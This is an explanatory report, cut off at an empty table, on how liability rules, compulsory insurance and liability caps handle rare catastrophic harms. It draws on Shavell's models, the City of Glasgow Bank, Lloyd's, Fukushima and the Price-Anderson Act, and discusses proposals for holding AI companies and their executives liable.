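# Liability, Insurance and Public Votes for Technologies That Could Cause Catastrophes

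## Why is liability a weak check on rare, very large harms?

Some technologies run for years without serious harm but can, on rare occasions, cause a disaster. Examples include nuclear reactors, offshore oil wells and laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, and lawyers and economists now ask whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) belongs with them. Under liability law, courts make whoever causes the harm pay for it. Legislatures also require operators to carry insurance, and some countries have held public votes on whether to have the technology at all.

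Liability is a natural place to start because it does not require an official to know in advance how an operator should run a reactor or a well. Liability rules are part of tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract, and they determine when a victim can recover losses from the person or firm that caused them. They work reasonably well for car crashes and faulty water heaters, but much less well for very unlikely, very large harms, mainly because the injurer cannot pay for the damage.

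### How liability puts a price on risk

A factory owner deciding how much to spend on safety weighs the cost against the benefit. If he never has to pay for damage to the neighbours, he leaves it out of the calculation. Economists call such damage an externality. If liability makes him pay for the neighbours' houses, he has the same reason to prevent an explosion as if the houses were his own.

The economist Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School did much of the formal work on this idea. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, expressed it in a short formula. Let *x* be what the injurer spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm if the accident happens. The total cost to society is

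*x + p(x)h*,

that is, the cost of care plus the expected harm (the probability multiplied by the size of the harm). If the injurer has to pay *h* after every accident, its own cost is the same expression, so the cheapest level of care for the injurer is also the cheapest for society. The injurer keeps spending until another dollar of care would reduce the expected harm by less than a dollar. This is what it means to price a risk: someone bears, as a cost, a sum that reflects both the probability and the harm.

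The discussion of catastrophic accidents relies on a handful of legal and financial terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tail risk | A very unlikely outcome whose harm is so large that it makes up much of the expected loss | A plant expects $1 million of minor damage a year and has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $50 billion accident, which adds $5 million a year to the expected loss |
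| Negligence | Liability only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care | A driver who hits a pedestrian pays if he was speeding and owes nothing if he drove carefully |
| Strict liability | Liability for harm caused, whether or not the injurer was careless | A demolition firm pays for the windows its explosives break, however careful it was |
| Limited liability | The rule that shareholders can lose what they invested and no more | Claims bankrupt a chemical company, and a shareholder who put in $10,000 loses $10,000 |
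| Liability cap | A ceiling set by law on what an injurer must pay for one accident | An accident does $5 billion of damage, the cap is $1 billion, and the operator owes $1 billion |
| Liability insurance | A contract under which an insurer pays claims against the injurer in return for a premium | A haulage firm pays $50,000 a year and its insurer covers claims up to $10 million |

In Shavell's basic model, negligence and strict liability both lead injurers to take the right amount of care. Negligence requires a court to work out how much care was worth taking and how much the injurer took, while strict liability only requires it to measure the harm. A firm that meets the negligence standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so its prices leave them out and it sells more than it would if it bore their cost. Shavell noted that negligence is nevertheless the dominant rule, and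 that courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. If a plant carries a small risk of a very large accident even when it is run well, a negligence rule leaves that risk with the neighbours.

### Liability compared with regulation

The main alternative to making injurers pay after harm occurs is to regulate their conduct beforehand. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) identified four considerations that decide which approach works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the full harm, whether anyone would sue the injurer, and what each system costs to run.

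Liability usually makes better use of knowledge about risk than regulation does. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) modeled firms that each know how much harm they could do, and a regulator who knows only how that harm varies across the industry. The regulator has to set one standard for every firm. The best single standard suits a firm of average danger, so safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Under liability, each firm adjusts its care to its own risk. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued similarly in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that liability lets AI companies, which hold most of the expertise, work out what makes a system safe. But regulation can have the advantage when the regulator knows something about the hazard that firms do not. Shavell extended his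 model to this case and showed that firms that underestimate the danger take too little care unless a rule requires more.

Injurers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, or may never be sued, and both are reasons to favour regulation over liability. A safety rule applies to a firm whatever its assets, and an inspector can enforce it without waiting for a victim to come forward.

It is harder to say whether liability or regulation costs less to run. A liability system costs little until somebody is hurt, while a regulator has to write rules and check compliance even at plants that will never have an accident. For that reason, *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a chapter published by the National Academy of Engineering in 1994, described tort law as the better tool for very low-probability events. But lawsuits are expensive. The estimates that Shavell collected in his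 survey suggest a dollar or more of administrative cost for every dollar that reaches a victim. The 1994 chapter also lists firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause as a reason to prefer regulation. Tail risks often combine a low probability with harm too large for the firm to pay for, and where one accident could cost billions, saving money on inspectors is a weak argument for relying on lawsuits.

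In Shavell's 1983 model, it is usually best to combine a minimum regulatory standard with liability. The regulator can then set a somewhat lower standard than it would need without liability, because liability pushes the more dangerous firms to exceed it. But if firms own too little, or are too unlikely to be sued, none of them does more than the standard requires, so liability adds nothing to regulation.

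### When the harm exceeds what the injurer owns

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" when it cannot pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyses how this affects behaviour before an accident. A person with $30,000 in assets loses $30,000 whether he causes $30,000 of harm or $100,000, so the harm beyond his assets gives him no extra reason to be careful.

In the formula, an injurer with assets *A* facing a possible harm *H* no longer minimises *x + p(x)H*. It minimises

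*x + p(x) · min(A, H)*,

where *min(A, H)* is the smaller of the two amounts. As long as *A* is at least as large as *H*, nothing changes. Once *H* is larger, under strict liability the firm takes less care than society would want, and the gap widens as its assets shrink.

A hypothetical company has assets of $10 billion and runs a plant where an accident could cause $100 billion of harm. The accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and a precaution that costs $20 million a year would cut that to 1 in 2,000. The company is strictly liable, has no insurance and cares only about its expected costs.

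| Per year | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss without the precaution | $100 million | $10 million |
| Expected loss with the precaution | $50 million | $5 million |
| Expected saving from the precaution | $50 million | $5 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $20 million | $20 million |
| Net result | gain of $30 million | loss of $15 million |

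The company skips the $20 million precaution because it counts only ten cents of every dollar of harm. It has not miscalculated, and it need not be unusually callous. Liability still has some effect, since the company would pay up to $5 million for the same reduction in risk. It would spend $20 million only if it had more than $40 billion to lose.

The problem also affects the decision to build the plant. Suppose the plant earns $60 million a year before any safety or accident costs. Even with the precaution, society bears $20 million for safety and $50 million in expected harm, so the plant is a net loss. But the company can skip the precaution and expect to keep $50 million a year. Shavell gave the example of an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage, because it cannot be made to pay more than its assets.

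Liability also gives a firm no financial reason to make a disaster smaller if the smaller disaster would still bankrupt it. A containment structure that reduced the harm from an accident from $100 billion to $20 billion, without changing its probability, would save society an expected $80 million a year. It would save the company nothing, because either accident would bankrupt it.

Negligence does somewhat better than strict liability here. If a court would find the company careless for leaving out the precaution, spending the $20 million frees it from all liability, so it saves the whole $10 million of expected payments instead of half. A company with $10 billion would still refuse, but one with just over $20 billion would take the precaution, while the threshold under strict liability is $40 billion. Shavell's 1986 paper proved that injurers start to take proper care at a lower level of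 assets under negligence than under strict liability. As described above, however, the careful company then pays nothing towards the remaining $50 million a year of expected harm.

A company can partly choose how much it has to lose. Limited liability protects its shareholders' other wealth from claims, and injurers can shield assets too, a complication that Shavell (2005) acknowledged when discussing his model in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

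### What insurance changes

Insurance can replace a remote, ruinous bill with a yearly premium the company can afford. If an insurer covered the full $100 billion in the example and charged exactly the expected harm, the premium would be $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it. The company would spend $20 million on the precaution to save $50 million in premiums, which is the decision society wants.

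But a company with $10 billion has little reason to buy such a policy. It would pay $100 million a year to remove an expected cost of $10 million, and nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses that otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell found that an injurer who considers only expected cost buys no cover in this position. A risk-averse injurer buys it only if its assets are above a certain level. So the firms most likely to leave victims unpaid are also the least likely to insure, unless the law requires them to.

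Insurance can help even if it covers only part of the harm. Shavell described a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he can lose only his $100,000, so his expected cost is $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of $5,000, which is much closer to the expected harm of $10,000.

This depends on the insurer being able to see how careful the firm is, so that it can charge careless firms more. If it can't, the firm pays the same premium whatever it does and someone else settles the claims, so it takes less care, which economists call moral hazard. Shavell gives the example of a utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy on its nuclear plant. If the insurer can check the equipment but can't judge how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may cut back on training. Without the policy,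 it would have had its own $200 million at stake. Shavell concluded that in such cases, allowing only firms with enough assets into the business can work better than compulsory insurance, although it also shuts out some firms whose activity would be worth its risk.

The amount of insurance available is also limited. Weil told AXRP that, as he understood it, existing policies tend to be capped at around $10 billion. A policy of that size plus the company's own $10 billion would leave four-fifths of the loss in the example uncovered.

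### Harm that never reaches a court

A rich defendant can also escape payment if nobody sues. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who cannot pay from injurers who are not caught, two problems that earlier writers had often treated as one. Shavell's 1983 model accounts for the second problem with *q*, the probability that a lawsuit follows the harm, so the injurer minimises *x + p(x) · q · min(A, H)*. If *q* is one half, the company in the example values the precaution at $2.5 million instead of $5 million.

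One reason *q* may be low is that victims must prove cause. Courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if it was more than 50% likely to have caused the loss. Suppose a factory's emissions cause 30% of the cases of a cancer in its district, and nothing distinguishes its victims from the other patients. Each patient's cancer is then only 30% likely to have come from the factory, so every claim fails and the factory pays nothing. Some courts have instead awarded damages in proportion to the probability of causation, which would make the factory pay 30% of each patient's loss. Shavell showed that this can restore the right incentive if the court can work out the percentage.

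Harm that appears late is harder to prove. *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance* (1987) observed that people may not know of a subtle exposure, such as to a carcinogen in the water supply. If the illness takes thirty years to appear, the records may be gone, the company may have closed and paid out its profits, and the time limit for suing may have passed.

When injurers often escape liability, the usual correction is to charge those who are caught punitive damages, which are awards above the harm done. If one injurer in two pays, the court doubles the award. This works as long as the injurer can pay the extra amount, so it fails for the largest harms. If a court raises a $100 billion judgment to $200 billion, a company with $10 billion will still pay $10 billion.

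Some legal rules also directly limit liability for rare or very large losses. Courts may limit damages because nobody could have expected so large a loss, and legislatures have capped damages for whole industries, including nuclear power. Courts also excuse injurers from liability for freak accidents. Shavell's survey gives the example of a dog that drinks nitroglycerin left at a mining site and explodes. Shavell objected that any accident looks extraordinarily unlikely if described in enough detail. When rare, very large losses make up much of the expected loss, exempting injurers from liability for outcomes nobody foresaw removes much of their reason to take care.

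Weil calls harms "practically non-compensable" if nobody could sue afterwards or if no firm or insurer could pay for them. They include human extinction, any collapse severe enough to stop the courts from working, and smaller disasters, such as an accident that kills a million people. For AI, he proposes adding punitive damages to less severe accidents that could have gone much worse, while courts can still award them and companies can still pay.

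### Possible remedies

Each of the following addresses some part of the problem.

- The law can reach the owners' wealth, by making a parent company or the shareholders pay what the company cannot, as some jurisdictions have done.
- A legislature can make insurance a condition of operating, so that the firm pays for expected harm through its premiums.
- Firms in an industry can pool their resources, so that an accident at one of them draws on the assets of all.
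- The state can charge a fee in advance equal to the expected harm, which a firm may be able to afford even when it could never pay for the accident itself.
- A regulator can require the precaution outright, whatever the firm owns.

Most of these require someone to estimate how likely an accident is before it happens. Ordinary strict liability doesn't, because a court waits for the accident and then only has to measure the damage. An insurer needs the probability to set a premium, and an agency needs it to set a fee or decide which precautions are worth requiring. The worked example assumed a probability of 1 in 1,000. For a technology that has never caused a disaster, the true figure might be ten times higher or lower, so the right fee for the plant without the precaution could be anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion a year. Should courts, insurers, experts or voters choose the number,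 and can any of them estimate it well enough?

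## What happened where liability had no limit?

If firms take too little care because they have too little to lose, lawmakers could let claimants take more from them. A company already owes the full amount of any judgment against it unless a statute sets a cap. But its shareholders have limited liability, and its executives usually pay nothing unless a court finds that they broke a duty of their own. Companies, shareholders and executives have all faced unlimited liability in some cases. British bank shareholders faced it in the nineteenth century, nuclear operators face it in Japan and Switzerland, and in 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay about 13 trillion yen.

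### Shareholders: the City of Glasgow Bank

In 1878 the City of Glasgow Bank had the third-largest branch network in the United Kingdom. If it could not pay its debts, its shareholders had to make up the difference from their own wealth. In June of that year the bank reported £1.5 million of equity (assets minus debts) and a healthy dividend, and in October it closed. *Desperate adventurers and men of straw*, an article by Button, Knott and colleagues in the Bank of England's *Quarterly Bulletin*, describes how four borrowers had taken three-quarters of the bank's loans while false accounts hid the losses. After the closure, accountants found that the bank's debts exceeded its assets by £5.2 million.

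The liquidators first asked shareholders for £500 per share, more than a teacher earned in four years. Only a third of them could pay in full. Shareholders were jointly liable, so those who still had money had to cover those who did not, and five months later the liquidators asked for another £2,250 per share. A third of the shareholders eventually paid almost three-quarters of the shortfall. The Caledonian, a small bank, owed £11,000 because it had accepted £400 of the shares as security for a loan to a whisky distillery.

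The calls bankrupted the vast majority of the stockholders (Acheson and Turner, 2008, *The death blow to unlimited liability in Victorian Britain*). Of the 1,819 people liable, 254 were still solvent, or about one in seven, according to *City Of Glasgow Bank, Glasgow*, a page on the architecture website Archiseek.

Unlimited shareholder liability worked as a way of compensating creditors. Depositors and holders of the bank's notes recovered everything, because the shareholders together had enough money to cover the loss. Few shareholders tried to hide their assets, and many travelled to Glasgow to hand over the money in person.

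But unlimited liability did not stop the City Bank from making the loans, and it may even have made outsiders less watchful. According to a history of Scottish banking reproduced by Electric Scotland, other bankers never had full confidence in the bank, but the public trusted it because so many people were liable for its debts without limit. The general manager and one director went to prison for 18 months, and five other directors for eight months.

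Critics at the time expected unlimited liability to drive out the shareholders best able to pay. The banking writer George Rae predicted that "men of wealth and position would gradually sell out", leaving creditors with a guarantee from people who owned nothing. Button and colleagues found no strong evidence that this happened. They cited Acheson and Turner, who studied the ownership records of major Scottish banks and found that the proportion of shareholders with little wealth was small before the failure and did not grow immediately afterwards.

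Two rules helped prevent this, though. A bank's directors had to approve every transfer of shares, and because they usually held large stakes themselves, they had good reason to reject a buyer who could not meet a call. Shareholders also remained liable after selling. In Scotland, they could still owe money for debts the bank had run up while they held the shares, and in England and Ireland they remained liable for three years after the sale. Modern stock exchanges, where strangers trade shares in seconds, have neither safeguard.

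Public opinion turned against the rule. Donors gave £379,670 to a relief fund for the shareholders, and the Companies Act 1879 let banks adopt "reserve liability", under which a shareholder owed at most a fixed multiple of his investment. Of the British banks that Button and colleagues tabulated, 89 had unlimited liability in 1869 and two in 1889. By 1885 the average shareholder in a bank with reserve liability could lose about £3 for every £1 invested. *The case for tiered liability* (2025), a working paper from the London School of Economics, argues that Parliament would have done better to keep heavier liability for insiders, who had information and made the decisions, while protecting outside shareholders. People raised the idea at the time, and the paper argues that the reasons for rejecting it were overstated.

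### Shareholders: the Lloyd's Names

Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, relied on unlimited personal liability for another century. Its capital came from wealthy individuals called Names, who joined insurance syndicates and pledged everything they owned to pay their share of the claims. Unlike the Glasgow shareholders, Names did not have to cover what other Names failed to pay.

Lloyd's of London lost about £8 billion over the underwriting years 1988 to 1992. Storms and industrial accidents caused part of the loss, and American claims for asbestos disease and pollution, many of them on policies written decades earlier, caused much of the rest. A syndicate closed its accounts for each year by paying the next year's members to take over its remaining liabilities. The unlimited liability therefore fell largely on people who had played no part in accepting the risk. A dentist who joined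 in 1985, for example, could owe money for asbestos that an American factory had used in the 1950s.

Thousands of Names refused to pay or sued. Some alleged that Lloyd's had recruited them to share asbestos losses that insiders already expected. The English courts rejected this claim in 2000 and again on appeal in 2002. In 1996 Lloyd's offered the Names a settlement worth about £3.2 billion and moved its old liabilities into a separate company, Equitas. By then Lloyd's had also begun to admit corporate members with limited liability, and these soon supplied most of the market's capital.

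### Does greater exposure reduce risk-taking?

American banking is a better test of deterrence than any single collapse, because states had different liability rules at the same time. From the early nineteenth century until the 1930s, shareholders in most American banks had double liability, which was far from unlimited. If a bank failed, someone holding a share with a par value of $100 could lose what he had paid for it and owe up to another $100.

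Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, compared banks in states with double liability and banks in states with ordinary limited liability from 1892 to 1930. In normal years, more banks failed in the limited-liability states, but during banking crises, particularly in 1930, more failed in the double-liability states. He concluded that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability when distress was widespread.

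Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, found the opposite for the Great Depression. They collected records of about 4,200 individual banks, whereas Grossman had used state-level data. They compared banks of similar size in neighbouring states in the same Federal Reserve district. They also checked their results against nationally regulated banks, which had double liability in every state, to see whether one state had simply suffered a worse depression than its neighbour.

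Banks with ordinary limited liability had a distress rate 29% higher than banks with double liability. They were 20% more likely to close permanently and 69% more likely to be taken over, which was often how failing banks disappeared at the time. Under double liability, shareholders made their extra payment only after a bank had failed, so the payment could not have kept it solvent. This suggests that the difference came from how people behaved beforehand. Managers may have made safer loans, or depositors may have been slower to panic. The two groups had similar borrowing and cash reserves in 1928, so any extra risk was not visible in those figures.

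The closer matching makes this the stronger evidence on crises, although Aldunate and colleagues acknowledged that earlier studies had mixed results. Double liability still disappeared soon after Congress created deposit insurance in 1933. Many shareholders had received demands for payment when the Depression had already hurt them, and many had never had a say in running the bank.

In New England, laws unrelated to banking changed bankers' personal exposure. Under the older law of marriage, much of a wife's property passed to her husband, and his creditors could take it. States then passed laws that let married women keep their own property. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, used bankers' wedding dates to measure their exposure between 1867 and 1880. A banker who married after his state changed the law could keep part of the household's wealth out of his creditors'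 reach, unlike one who had married before the change.

Banks run by the better-protected men borrowed more against their capital, took longer to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest where the law had protected the most wealth. Wedding dates are not quite random, and these were small regional banks, but the study comes close to isolating the effect of giving decision-makers less to lose.

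All of this research studied bank failures, where shareholders or managers might plausibly cover part of the loss. None of it measured how people behave when the possible harm is a thousand times what they own.

### Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal

In "Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts" (*Yale Law Journal*, 1991), the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman made the best-known modern case for ending limited liability, though only for torts. A bank that lends to a risky company can charge more interest or demand a guarantee from the owners, but a family living downwind of the company's plant can't negotiate such terms. Limited liability therefore lets shareholders keep the profits of a dangerous activity while the neighbours bear some of the harm.

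Their main change from the Glasgow rule was to make liability pro rata. If a company causes $10 billion of harm and can pay only $1 billion, its shareholders owe the remaining $9 billion in proportion to their holdings. An investor with 1% of the shares owes $90 million, and one with a millionth of them owes $9,000. If a shareholder cannot pay, the victims lose that part, and the other shareholders don't owe any extra. Investors therefore don't need to know who the other shareholders are, which removes one of the main objections to trading such shares on an exchange. California applied a pro rata rule to its corporations until 1931.

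Hansmann and Kraakman also had to decide which shareholders would pay, since investors might sell as soon as they heard of an accident. They proposed holding liable those who owned shares when victims filed their claims, or when management learned that claims were very likely, if that came first. If the company had dissolved without a successor, its last shareholders would be liable.

The first replies were about the difficulty of collecting damages from shareholders. Janet Cooper Alexander pointed out in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1992 that a court in the state where an accident happened may have no jurisdiction over shareholders who live elsewhere. Victims might have to pursue thousands of people in dozens of states, many of them for sums smaller than the legal fees. Hansmann and Kraakman thought federal legislation could deal with much of this.

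Joseph Grundfest argued in the *Yale Law Journal* the same year that the shares would end up with owners from whom nobody could collect. A share in a dangerous company is worth more to a foreign fund or a shell company with no other assets than to a wealthy American, because the shell will never pay the damages the company can't cover. Investors could also get the profits without the liability by buying a derivative, a contract that tracks the share price without making them the legal owner. Hansmann and Kraakman replied that such arrangements cost money and would not remove all the liability, so shareholders would still bear more of the harm than under limited liability.

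The Scottish records do not settle this dispute. Wealthy Victorians did not sell their shares, but most of the bank's shareholders lived in Scotland, where its directors could vet them, and there was no derivatives market. Pro rata liability removes the directors' reason to vet buyers, and that vetting kept shares in the hands of people who could pay.

### Companies: nuclear operators

In Japan, Germany and Switzerland, the operator of a nuclear plant is strictly liable for an accident, generally with no cap on the amount. Under a rule called channelling, only the operator is liable to the victims, not the firms that supplied the reactor and its parts. The operator must also carry a minimum amount of insurance or other financial cover, which is far less than a severe accident could cost.

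| Country | Cap on the operator's liability | Cover required for a power reactor site |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | None | 120 billion yen (under $1 billion at recent exchange rates) |
| Germany, until its last reactors closed in 2023 | None in most cases | €2.5 billion, mostly through guarantees among the companies that owned the reactors |
| Switzerland | None | About €1.2 billion since 2022 |

When damage exceeds the required cover, victims depend on what the operator owns. In parliamentary testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, a Canadian official said he expected unlimited liability to use up the operator's capital after an accident in Switzerland or Germany. The plants would still be standing, and someone would have to run them or find another use for them. He thought the practical outcome might not differ much from that under a liability cap, although the legal position would.

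Solomon, Whipple and Okrent (1978) had made a similar argument in more detail in *More on Insurance and Catastrophic Events*. Critics of the American cap on nuclear liability complained that it left victims unprotected. In response, the researchers asked how much victims could recover in other industries, where no statute limited the operator's liability. In one example, an airliner crashes into a crowded stadium and kills 20,000 people. At $1 million per death, they estimated the liability at about $20 billion. The ten largest aircraft manufacturers and the twenty largest airlines together had less than that in available assets, and most large companies carried only $25 million to $50 million of liability insurance.

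A dam failure could be far worse. An engineer testified that the collapse of the Auburn dam, then planned for northern California, could kill up to a million people and destroy as much as $50 billion of property. On the same assumptions, the total loss would be $1.05 trillion, while the state of California carried $50 million of insurance for dams and aircraft together.

Solomon and colleagues gave reasons why victims could collect less than even a company's stated assets. An accident destroys some of those assets, and a forced sale of the rest raises less than their stated value. Courts might hesitate to ruin shareholders who had done nothing wrong. Owners can also shield assets in advance. In shipping, a parent company could set up a separate holding company for each vessel, so that after an accident victims could claim only against a firm whose sole asset was the wreck. Payment may also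 depend on a long dispute about fault. After the Baldwin Hills dam in Los Angeles collapsed in 1963, its owner's insurers blamed nearby oil drilling, the oil companies denied responsibility, and nobody paid until the state passed an emergency law.

The figures are rough because the accident estimates are meant only to give the right order of magnitude, and companies disclosed their insurance in conversations they did not want quoted. But the gaps are so wide that they would remain even if the figures were several times too high or too low.

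Their further claim, that a cap on nuclear liability does little to weaken incentives for safety, is less convincing. They argued that a utility already stands to lose a plant worth about $1 billion, so liability for the very largest accidents adds little to its expected costs. That may be true for the utility, but harm beyond what it could pay for can still make up much of society's expected loss.

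### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. The plant belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), whose liability had no cap. In December 2023 the Japanese government estimated the total cost at 23.4 trillion yen. Compensation to people and businesses made up 9.2 trillion of that, and the rest was for cleaning up the land and dismantling the plant.

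TEPCO had the required cover of 120 billion yen, about half of one percent of that amount. Private nuclear insurers in Japan did not cover earthquakes and tsunamis, so the state paid the money under an indemnity contract for which operators pay a fee.

TEPCO could not pay the rest, and the government chose not to let it go bankrupt. Within months the government set up a public body, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation, which raises money with state backing and passes it to TEPCO to pay claims. TEPCO repays the money over decades, and the country's other nuclear operators contribute too, so part of the cost falls on electricity customers who never dealt with TEPCO. In 2012 the state also put 1 trillion yen into TEPCO and took control of it. This diluted the existing shareholders' stakes, but they would probably have lost them entirely in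 an ordinary bankruptcy.

Japan's Board of Audit calculated in November 2026 that the state would recover the money it provided for TEPCO's compensation payments in fiscal 2050 at the earliest, and 15 years later if TEPCO's share price stayed at its current level, according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). The state expects to recover part of the money by selling its TEPCO shares. FACTA's *東電「外部資本注入」／ろくな実績なき「横尾敬介新会長」抜擢の怪* (2026) reported in August that TEPCO remained effectively insolvent and was looking for outside investors.

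Courts are still working through the claims. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to 103 evacuees, or roughly 870,000 yen each, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*. The court held TEPCO liable regardless of negligence but did not hold the government responsible, because the accident might well have happened even if regulators had used their powers. So the state has financed most of the compensation without being legally liable for it.

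Strict liability helped the victims because they never had to prove that TEPCO had been careless. Without a cap, the company also could not declare its debt settled at some early figure. But the victims got their money because the government decided to provide it. Unlimited liability had not led TEPCO to protect the plant against a large tsunami, though we cannot tell from a single accident whether a cap would have made the company even more careless.

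### Executives: the TEPCO judgments

In 2012, a group of TEPCO shareholders sued former executives on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to TEPCO and not directly to evacuees. They sought 22 trillion yen, including 8 trillion to decommission the plant (Fortune, 2022).

In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of the former executives, including the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, to pay about 13 trillion yen, or $94 billion. The presiding judge wrote that they "fundamentally lacked safety awareness and a sense of responsibility", according to Yamaguchi's *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (2022). The court reasoned that the executives had known a major tsunami could cause a serious accident, and that the company could have made key rooms watertight in about two years, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former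 TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). Similar work had already been done in other parts of the plant and at plants run by other utilities.

Nobody could have expected the four to pay the award. If each had owned 1 billion yen, together they would have covered about 0.03% of it.

The Tokyo High Court overturned the judgment on 6 June 2025. Much of the case concerned a government earthquake assessment from 2002, which implied that a very large tsunami could reach the plant. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reported that the appeal court found the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami that struck. The plaintiffs' lawyer Hiroyuki Kawai objected that on this reasoning nobody could be liable for neglecting earthquakes and tsunamis, because nobody can yet predict them, according to an Associated Press report carried by MarketBeat.

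The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, which reviews events up to early 2026, lists no ruling in the suit after the 2025 decision. The only criminal trial over the meltdown ended without a conviction in March 2025, when the Supreme Court made the acquittal of two former executives final, TerraDaily reported.

The executives' liability had no ceiling, but unlike the company's, it depended on fault. A court had to find that they should have acted on the evidence they had, and evidence of a tail risk is likely to be thin and disputed. In another Japanese case, in March 2026, the Toyama District Court rejected a request to halt the planned restart of two reactors by shareholders of Hokuriku Electric Power, who argued that a major accident could do the company irreparable damage. The presiding judge said that a decision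 to restart the reactors after experts had examined their safety would not normally breach the duty of care, according to Kyodo's *Court rejects shareholders' bid to halt planned restart of Shika reactors*. By that reasoning, executives who follow expert advice would normally be safe from liability, even if the experts turn out to be badly wrong.

### An "unlimited liability corporation" for AI

A proposal that circulated online in 2026 would apply unlimited personal liability to AI companies. If a company's AI killed a very large number of people, perhaps a million or more, a legislature could designate the company an "unlimited liability corporation". Anyone suing it could then take the personal assets of its chief executive, chief financial officer and other decision-makers, and possibly those of its employees and shareholders. Bereaved relatives would have to prove that the company's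 actions had led to the deaths, but apparently not that any particular executive had been careless, so the defence that succeeded in Tokyo would be unavailable.

According to the proposal, executives who could imagine such a law would think differently about building a dangerous system, even if they believed a competitor would build it anyway. The proposal did not include enacting the law now.

Unlimited companies exist in British law and in parts of Canada, but their members choose that form before doing business. A legislature that singled out one company after a disaster would conflict with the US Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish named people without trial. A general law passed in advance and applied by the courts would be easier to defend, and executives would have more reason to believe it would be enforced.

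The New England study is the best evidence that such a threat could deter, since bankers with more of their own wealth at stake ran safer banks. But those bankers knew the rule when they made their loans, and bank failures were familiar events that left the courts working. An AI executive would discount the threat because the disaster might never happen, legislatures might not act afterwards, and the money might be somewhere else by then. A lawsuit would not deter someone who expected to die in the disaster. The threat might deter more if it applied to disasters that killed thousands and left governments standing, but the proposal reserves designation for much larger ones.

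Making executives personally liable without limit would do very little for the victims. At the $1 million per death that Solomon and colleagues used in 1978, a million deaths come to $1 trillion. Ten executives worth $5 billion each could pay 5% of that if they hid nothing, and much of their wealth would probably be shares in the company that caused the disaster. Creditors in Glasgow recovered in full because the shareholders' combined wealth exceeded the loss. After Fukushima, the loss exceeded the company's wealth, and compensation came to depend on the government.

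The proposal's author expected that nobody would want to invest in a company with this status. If companies were designated only after the fact, shareholders would have no time to sell, but investors and managers could prepare as soon as they took the threat seriously. If the law made shareholders liable, Grundfest's objection would apply, because an AI company has no equivalent of the Scottish directors who approved each buyer. Executives could move assets to relatives or trusts, much as the marriage laws had put wives' property beyond the reach of creditors. Some would decline the job, and those who thought a catastrophe likely would have the most reason to. That could leave the decisions to people who believed it would never happen.

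## Why was nuclear liability capped in the United States, and what did the cap cost?

Unlike Japan, the United States has capped nuclear liability since 1957. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the nuclear industry pays for damage from an accident up to a limit, currently about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any damage beyond that.

### Why companies wanted a cap

In 1954 Congress ended the federal monopoly on nuclear technology and invited private companies to build power reactors, but few wanted to. Reitze and Rowe (1987), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, wrote that the industry considered a major accident unlikely but feared that the claims could use up all the available insurance and leave companies with enormous losses. Suppliers were especially exposed, because a firm that earned a few thousand dollars from a valve could face claims for a whole disaster. In 1956 a Westinghouse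 executive told Congress that the company could not risk its financial stability on a comparatively small project.

Insurers formed pools, groups that share one class of large risks, but could offer only $60 million of cover per reactor. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked Brookhaven National Laboratory how much harm an accident could do. WASH-740, the laboratory's report of March 1957, assumed a large reactor about 30 miles from a major city. In the worst case, it estimated 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage, or about $80 billion at today's prices. It did not calculate how likely this was. The insurers' $60 million would have covered less than 1% of the property damage.

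Congress passed the Act six months later. The government promised to pay up to $500 million on top of the private insurance, and nobody could owe more than the combined $560 million. In return, the owner of a large reactor paid the government about $90,000 a year, according to *How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry*, a 1990 note in a Columbia University law journal. Companies ordered six reactors in the 1950s and 88 in the 1960s. Demand for electricity was also growing quickly, so the orders alone can't show how much of the increase was due to the cap.

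Congress meant the Act to last ten years but kept renewing it, and gradually moved the cost from the government to the industry.

| Year | Private insurance | Second layer | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
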